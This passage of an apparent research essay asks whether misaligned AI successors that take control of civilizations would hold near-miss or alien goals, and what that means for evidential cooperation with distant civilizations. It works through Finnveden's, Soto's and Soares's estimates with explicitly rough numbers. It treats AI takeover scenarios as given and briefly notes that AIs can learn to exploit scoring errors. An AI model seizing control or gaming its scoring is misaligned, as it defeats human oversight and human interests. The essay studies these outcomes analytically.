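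On this view, a misaligned successor is considerably better than nobody ever using the resources of other galaxies. It is somewhat worse than Earth producing no spacefaring civilization, since aliens might then use those resources. Greenblatt says he has very little confidence in the numbers. They are also for misaligned AIs in general, so they don't directly show that near-miss successors would be better than alien ones. But if most alien goals are worth nothing, the one ninth would have to come mainly from AIs whose values overlap with ours.

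A critic replied that the expected value of control by misaligned AI is probably negative, partly because the critic gives extra weight to suffering. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect extremely bad worlds rather than worlds of roughly no value with some chance of being good. He also guessed that, for the same amount of computing, the worst possible experiences might be five times as bad as the best are good.

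Those guesses give a sense of how rare the worst near misses would have to be. Suppose an ordinary near miss is worth one ninth of the best possible future, an alien goal is worth nothing, and the worst kind of near miss is five times as bad as the best future is good. If p is the chance that a near miss is of the worst kind, near misses are better on average only when

(1 − p) × 1/9 > 5p

This holds when p is below about 2 percent. Nobody knows whether p is that low, and the experiments on today's AI were not designed to measure p.

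## What does the answer imply about the values of distant trading partners?

Whether misaligned successors tend to have near-miss or alien goals affects what a trader on Earth should expect distant civilizations to value. A simple model of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) gives a rough idea of how much this matters, but nearly all its inputs are guesses.

### Cooperating with agents you can't reach

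*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Caspar Oesterheld, 2017) introduces the idea with a game for 20 players who can't communicate. A player who cooperates gives each of the other 19 players $2, and a player who defects keeps $5. Defecting earns a player $5 more whatever the others do, but each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and only $5 if everyone defects.

Now suppose the organiser has picked players who think alike about such puzzles. Your choice can't cause anyone else to cooperate, but it is evidence about what they will do. If your cooperating raises the chance that each other player cooperates by d, it costs you $5 and you can expect to gain

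19 × $2 × d = $38d

This is worth it if d is more than about 13 percent. People who think only the effects of a choice should count will still defect, and ECL gives them no reason to cooperate.

Oesterheld then imagines a universe so large that it contains many agents who reason as we do but want other things. One of them cares only about reducing suffering and has already removed most of it nearby. She can either serve her own values by 1 more unit or create a happy society of artists and scientists, which serves the values of many distant agents by 100 units. Elsewhere, an art lover whose world is already full of interesting things could easily relieve the suffering around her. If the two think alike, each one's generosity is evidence that the other is generous too, and both gain. The agents you help don't have to be able to help you, because your choice is also evidence of what agents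 who can help you will do.

The players in the game all want money, so they know how to help one another, but distant agents have to work out what their partners want. Oesterheld recommends that they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values, which requires knowing roughly what values exist and how common they are. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats choosing a compromise as a bargaining problem in which no one is certain what the others value or what situation they are in.

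Some misaligned successors couldn't trade with distant partners. According to Oesterheld, a partner must care about the state of the world, including parts of it as distant as ours. An AI that wants a high score on its current task doesn't care about the wider world, so nobody far away can do anything for it, whereas one that wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are, qualifies.

### Finnveden's model

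In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden uses two numbers for each civilization i to work out how much more ECL should make us care about a civilization chosen at random. The first, v(i), is its value overlap with us, which is 1 if we care as much about benefits to its values as about benefits to our own, and 0 if we don't care about them at all. The second, c(i), is our acausal influence on it, meaning the probability that its choice follows ours rather than being independent of it.

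Suppose we can benefit our own values by x units or a random civilization's values by 1 unit. Without ECL, the second option is worth f to us, where f is the average overlap between our values and theirs, so we should choose the first only if x is greater than f.

With ECL, we also have to count what our choice suggests about everyone else's. If we help ourselves, each civilization i is more likely, by c(i), to help itself by x units, and we value that at x·v(i). If we help a random civilization, each civilization i is more likely, again by c(i), to do the same, and we value that at f. Adding up over all civilizations, the two options are worth

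helping ourselves: x Σcv

helping a random civilization: f Σc

We should therefore help ourselves only if x exceeds f × Σc/Σcv. ECL multiplies the value of helping a random civilization by Σc/Σcv, which is at least 1 because no overlap exceeds 1.

To estimate this multiplier, Finnveden splits our influence into two averages. Let a be our average influence on civilizations, weighted by their overlap with us, and let b be the average weighted by their lack of overlap:

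a = Σcv / Σv and b = Σc(1 − v) / Σ(1 − v)

With N civilizations, Σv is Nf and Σ(1 − v) is N(1 − f). Since Σc is the sum of Σcv and Σc(1 − v), the multiplier becomes

Σc/Σcv = 1 + (b/a) × (1 − f)/f

Finnveden thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he will end up with fairly simple values, such as a concern for pleasure, and that a third of the relevant evolved civilizations would then share them. Otherwise he expects his values to be complex, and to care about benefits to those civilizations 10 percent as much as benefits to his own. This gives

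f = ⅓ × ⅓ + ⅔ × 10% ≈ 18%

He feels "pretty clueless" about b/a but tries one third, which would mean we have a third as much influence on civilizations that don't share our values as on those that do. That makes the multiplier about 2.5. He calls these numbers terrible and expects that with more thought he would put the multiplier between 1.5 and 10.

Multiplying by f gives the total weight we should put on a random civilization's values:

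f + (b/a)(1 − f)

With Finnveden's guesses, this weight is 45 percent, up from 18 percent without ECL. The first term is the weight we would give anyway and the second is what ECL adds, so ECL makes the biggest proportional difference to people who care little about aliens. If f were only 2 percent and b/a were still one third, ECL would raise the weight from 2 percent to 35 percent, a multiplier of 17.

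### Putting misaligned AIs back in

These figures leave out civilizations run by misaligned AI. Finnveden treats them separately because evolved aliens probably have minds more like ours and face more similar decisions, so our choices are more likely to be evidence about theirs. He also thinks humanity may soon have unusual opportunities to help or harm the values of misaligned AIs, since it may be about to build some. He doesn't expect AI-run civilizations to greatly outnumber those with evolved values, so he thinks including them would at most double the value of helping distant civilizations in general.

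If misaligned successors have near-miss goals, their values are an imperfect copy of those of the evolved species that created them, and the values they share with us would mostly come from those species. If successors have alien goals, their values depend on how each civilization trained its AI, and we could learn much less about them by studying evolution.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Let m be the share of civilizations run by misaligned AI, and r the share of its creators' overlap with us that a typical AI keeps. If evolved civilizations have an average overlap of 18 percent, the average for the whole population is

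18% × (1 − m(1 − r))

Suppose half of all civilizations are run by misaligned AI. If these AIs keep half of their creators' overlap, the average overlap is 13.5 percent, and if they keep none, it is 9 percent. The weight that ECL gives to a random civilization also depends on whether our choices are evidence about what AIs do. The table compares the extreme where our choices are no evidence about AIs with the extreme where b/a is one third for the whole population, including AIs.

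| Who runs distant civilizations | Average overlap with us | Weight, no influence on AIs | Weight, b/a = ⅓ for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only agents with evolved values | 18% | 45% | 45% |
| Half near-miss AIs | 13.5% | 34% | 42% |
| Half alien AIs | 9% | 23% | 39% |

In the last column, the AIs' goals hardly matter. If our choices are evidence about theirs, ECL gives us a reason to help them even if we don't care about their values. The figures there fit Finnveden's expectation that ECL wouldn't give us reason to care about random AI values more than half as much as our own. If our choices aren't evidence about theirs, near-miss AIs raise the weight by about half compared with alien ones.

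The two hypotheses may also point to different columns. An AI that learned to think from its creators' writing might reason about cooperation much as they did, which would make our choices better evidence about its choices. This is speculative, and it could also apply to an AI with alien goals, which might learn its reasoning from its creators but get its goals from an accident of training.

The answer matters more if many civilizations lose control. If a third of them do, the average overlap is between 12 and 18 percent whatever the AIs want, which is a small range compared with our uncertainty about evolved aliens. If nine in ten do, the average overlap could be anywhere from 1.8 to 18 percent, and the values of misaligned AIs become one of the most important things to know about the universe's population.

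All of this assumes that a near-miss AI keeps a good part of its creators' overlap with our values. But v(i) measures how much we gain when an AI gets what it wants, so it depends on how close the outcome is to what we want. If value is fragile, the near-miss row of the table would look like the alien one. Near-miss AIs could even be worse than alien ones, because they might create minds that suffer. If their average overlap were −5 percent, which is outside Finnveden's scale, the average for the whole population would fall to 6.5 percent.

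### Helping someone whose goals you can't guess

The model assumes that we can deliver a unit of benefit to any civilization we like. Oesterheld thinks this assumption might fail. If small errors in our understanding of another species' values can ruin an attempt to serve them, we could devote a lot of resources to distant partners without doing them any good. He is still fairly optimistic, because people manage to help one another even though they can't describe their own values in detail. To learn about the values of intelligent species, he would start with evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution.

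That starting point would also help with near-miss successors, since we might guess that an AI built by a social species cares about something like status, loyalty or play. It wouldn't help us guess the values of a successor with alien goals, which might care about a pattern we have no name for.

The case for some efforts to benefit distant AIs doesn't depend much on what those AIs want, except that they must want something that resources can help them get. Finnveden suggests that aliens probably prefer more space to less, and would rather deal with cooperative agents than with ones prone to conflict. Both seem just as true of paperclip maximisers. He is mainly interested in efforts of this kind, such as ensuring that any AI humanity loses control of isn't spiteful and is willing to compromise.

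More specific gifts do depend on whether misaligned successors have near-miss or alien goals. Finnveden considers a case where many species dislike suffering but few share our idea of a good future. If ten times as many agents shared our view of suffering as shared our idea of a good future, and our influence on them were half as strong on average, ECL would give five times as much weight to reducing suffering. AIs with near-miss goals could add to the number of agents who dislike suffering, if that dislike is simple enough to survive the distortion of their makers' values. AIs with alien goals would mostly be indifferent to suffering.

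An alien goal could still be common. If many civilizations reward AIs for completing tasks, many of their successors might end up wanting power or high scores for their own sake, even if none of the species that built them did. An agent following ECL would then have many partners with similar values to consider. But if each training process produces its own peculiar goals, each goal is rare, and helping one AI achieve its goal does almost nothing for the others.

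### What others assume about distant AIs

Few writers have tried to estimate how the values of misaligned AIs are distributed, and those who have disagree. One forum commenter starts by treating all possible values as equally likely, then adjusts for natural selection, which favours values that correlate with genetic fitness, for culture, which changes values less predictably, and for the loss of species that destroy themselves. The commenter expects failed alignment to undo some of these effects, leaving the values of misaligned AIs closer to the original even spread, but leaves open whether alignment failures are usually near misses or big misses.

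The comment responded to Jim Buhler, who argues that values that encourage expansion should be more common among the civilizations that spread furthest. This selection could act on AIs as well as on evolved species. Another reader thought it was probably weak, because the people now competing to build advanced AI seem only somewhat more expansionist than average. Even strong selection would mostly favor a desire for resources, which does little to distinguish near-miss goals from alien ones.

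Soto (2024), in *Comparing Alignment to other AGI interventions*, needed a figure for a larger model and made a convenient assumption, that a random misaligned AI shares our values as often as AIs in the universe do overall. Let F be the share of all AIs with our values, s the share of civilizations with our values, and p the chance that any civilization aligns its AI. Then

F = sp + (1 − s)(1 − p)F

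The first term covers civilizations with our values that succeed at alignment. The second covers civilizations with other values that fail at alignment and happen to produce an AI with our values. If half of civilizations succeed and 10 percent of AIs share our values, s is about 11 percent.

The equation has no term for civilizations that share our values but fail to align their AIs, because Soto assumes that none of those AIs share our values. Yet he gives a misaligned AI from a very different species a 10 percent chance of sharing them. This fits neither hypothesis well. If misaligned AIs have near-miss goals, the failures of species like ours should resemble us most, and if their goals are alien, chance matches should be far rarer than 10 percent. Soto adopts the assumption about species like ours to keep the model simple, and it makes little difference when F is small. He also asks whether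 our values might be easier to evolve than to train, or whether many kinds of mind might come to hold them.

Soares gives the most pessimistic estimate in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, which his colleague Rob Bensinger expanded from a shorter draft. He compares losing our part of the universe to a random alien species that has solved its own alignment problem with losing it to a misaligned superintelligence built by humans. His odds, converted to percentages, are as follows.

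| Outcome by human standards | Aliens take over | Misaligned AI takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Some kind of utopia | 2% | About 0% |
| Pretty good, at least like a universe of fairly happy people | 43% | About 0% |
| Mediocre, with many conscious beings | 22% | 10% |
| Mediocre, with few or none | 27% | 90% |
| Worse than an empty universe | 5% | About 0% |

Soares says that he made these numbers up on the spot and that they are unstable. He expects aliens to overlap with us more than the AI would because they came from a process like the one that produced humans. The AI in his comparison is built by humans, and he still expects it to share almost nothing with us, so an AI built by another species would presumably share no more. This is close to the alien row of the earlier table, although Soares guesses that only a third of technologically advanced species lose control to their AI, which would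 put the average overlap at 12 percent.

His estimate for AI depends on how much evolution differs from training, and he made it before most of the experiments on the characters that language models learn. Those experiments are a reason to expect more overlap in content than he did, but a weaker reason to expect better outcomes, because his reasoning about optimisation would still have to be wrong.

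### Would our choices be evidence about theirs?

DiGiovanni (*Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, 2025) questions whether ECL gives people any reason to change what they do. In his model of decision-making, agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. He thinks this applies to humans and early AIs, and probably to advanced superintelligences.

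In Finnveden's model, the objection is that b/a is very small. With f at 18 percent, lowering b/a from one third to one tenth cuts the multiplier from 2.5 to about 1.5. At one hundredth, the multiplier is 1.05, and ECL adds less than one percentage point to the weight we put on a random civilization. A bigger universe doesn't change this, because only the ratio between the two kinds of influence matters, and adding civilizations of both kinds leaves it unchanged.

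Jim Buhler's *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* makes a similar case in more detail, though Buhler says that DiGiovanni makes it better and that he may no longer hold every view in the post. He argues that one agent's choice is evidence about another's only if they have compatible decision theories, similar ways of processing evidence, and similar evidence to process. He imagines Alice playing a one-off game after lunch, first against her pre-lunch self and then against a random believer in ECL elsewhere in the universe. Her earlier self is far more likely than the stranger to choose as she does, but might still choose differently, because people's judgements shift with their mood and with who is talking to them.

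Two agents who make similar choices therefore probably have a similar origin, which also tends to give them similar values. Buhler concludes that the agents Alice correlates with either roughly share her values or have values she can't predict, so she does best by pursuing her own.

Oesterheld argued that values and decision-making are largely independent. Sadists playing his 20-player game with hours of torture as the prize would have the same reason to cooperate as people playing for money. He also points out that Yudkowsky and Tomasik have quite different values, though both accept that a choice can matter for reasons beyond its effects. These examples show that agents who reason alike can want different things, but not how often they do, and b/a depends on that frequency.

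Finnveden notes that the argument for ECL is almost the same whatever you value, so people with different values might respond to it alike. But he also notes that your decision may be the strongest evidence about agents who resemble you in many ways, including their values. He estimates that your decision has at least 10 percent as much influence on humans with different values as on humans with the same values. Other supporters of ECL hope to avoid the problem by making the choice more abstract. Nearly every agent could face the choice of whether to commit, once and for all, to helping everyone who makes the same commitment, and at that level their situations might be similar enough even if their daily lives are not. Buhler would presumably reply that most agents never frame the question that way.

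DiGiovanni and Buhler seem to have the stronger case about misaligned successors, because a successor is deciding what to do with whole galaxies, perhaps after centuries of thought, while a person on Earth is deciding where to donate or what to work on. If the objection is right, successors' values matter to us mainly through f, which is how much we would care about those values anyway. The weight on a random civilization in the mixed population is then close to 13.5 percent if the AIs have near-miss goals and 9 percent if they have alien goals, with or without ECL.

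### How far evidence from one planet reaches

Human values are the only data behind Finnveden's 18 percent. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* suggests starting from the neutral assumption that a civilization descended from humans would produce about as much value per unit of resources as any other. This might hold because we know too little to expect a difference, or because only a narrow range of species ever gets into space. It fails if only our precise values count and we pass them on.

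The same post quotes DiGiovanni's earlier work on how little we can infer from humans, our only example. Humans have extended moral concern from their tribe to strangers and partly to animals, so they may be unusually kind. But they have also committed genocide and built factory farms, and they show more planned aggression than other primates. *What can we say about the cosmic host* suggests that attempts to reason from outside the human condition may be doomed, because people think about morality in a language shaped by human life.

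Some findings about AI are more likely than others to hold for distant species. If a species trains AI to imitate its writing, the AI should pick up concepts from that writing. If developers score an AI's work imperfectly, the AI can learn to exploit the errors in scoring. These mechanisms don't depend on human biology, so they are the best candidates for extrapolation. By contrast, a small network's preference for crosses over diamonds may not even carry over to larger networks on Earth. We also have no evidence about how many species write as much as we do, build AI that learns from text, or lose control of it.

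Distance may matter less than it seems if Buhler is right that, in a large enough universe, our choices would mostly be evidence about the choices of people very like us on planets very like Earth. The misaligned successors on those planets would come from AI trained on text very like ours, so experiments on today's language models would be reasonably good evidence about them. ECL would also add the least in this case, because those people already want much of what we want.

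Finnveden would leave most decisions about how humanity should eventually use its resources to future people, who will know far more about which value systems exist. He is more interested in avoiding early mistakes that they couldn't undo, such as letting an AI make a rash commitment to gain an advantage in bargaining with distant civilizations. He also considers shaping AI so that, if it ends up misaligned, it pursues values that distant misaligned AIs would approve of. He finds it very hard to tell which changes would help, and it would be harder still if the distant AIs have goals that nobody on Earth could name.
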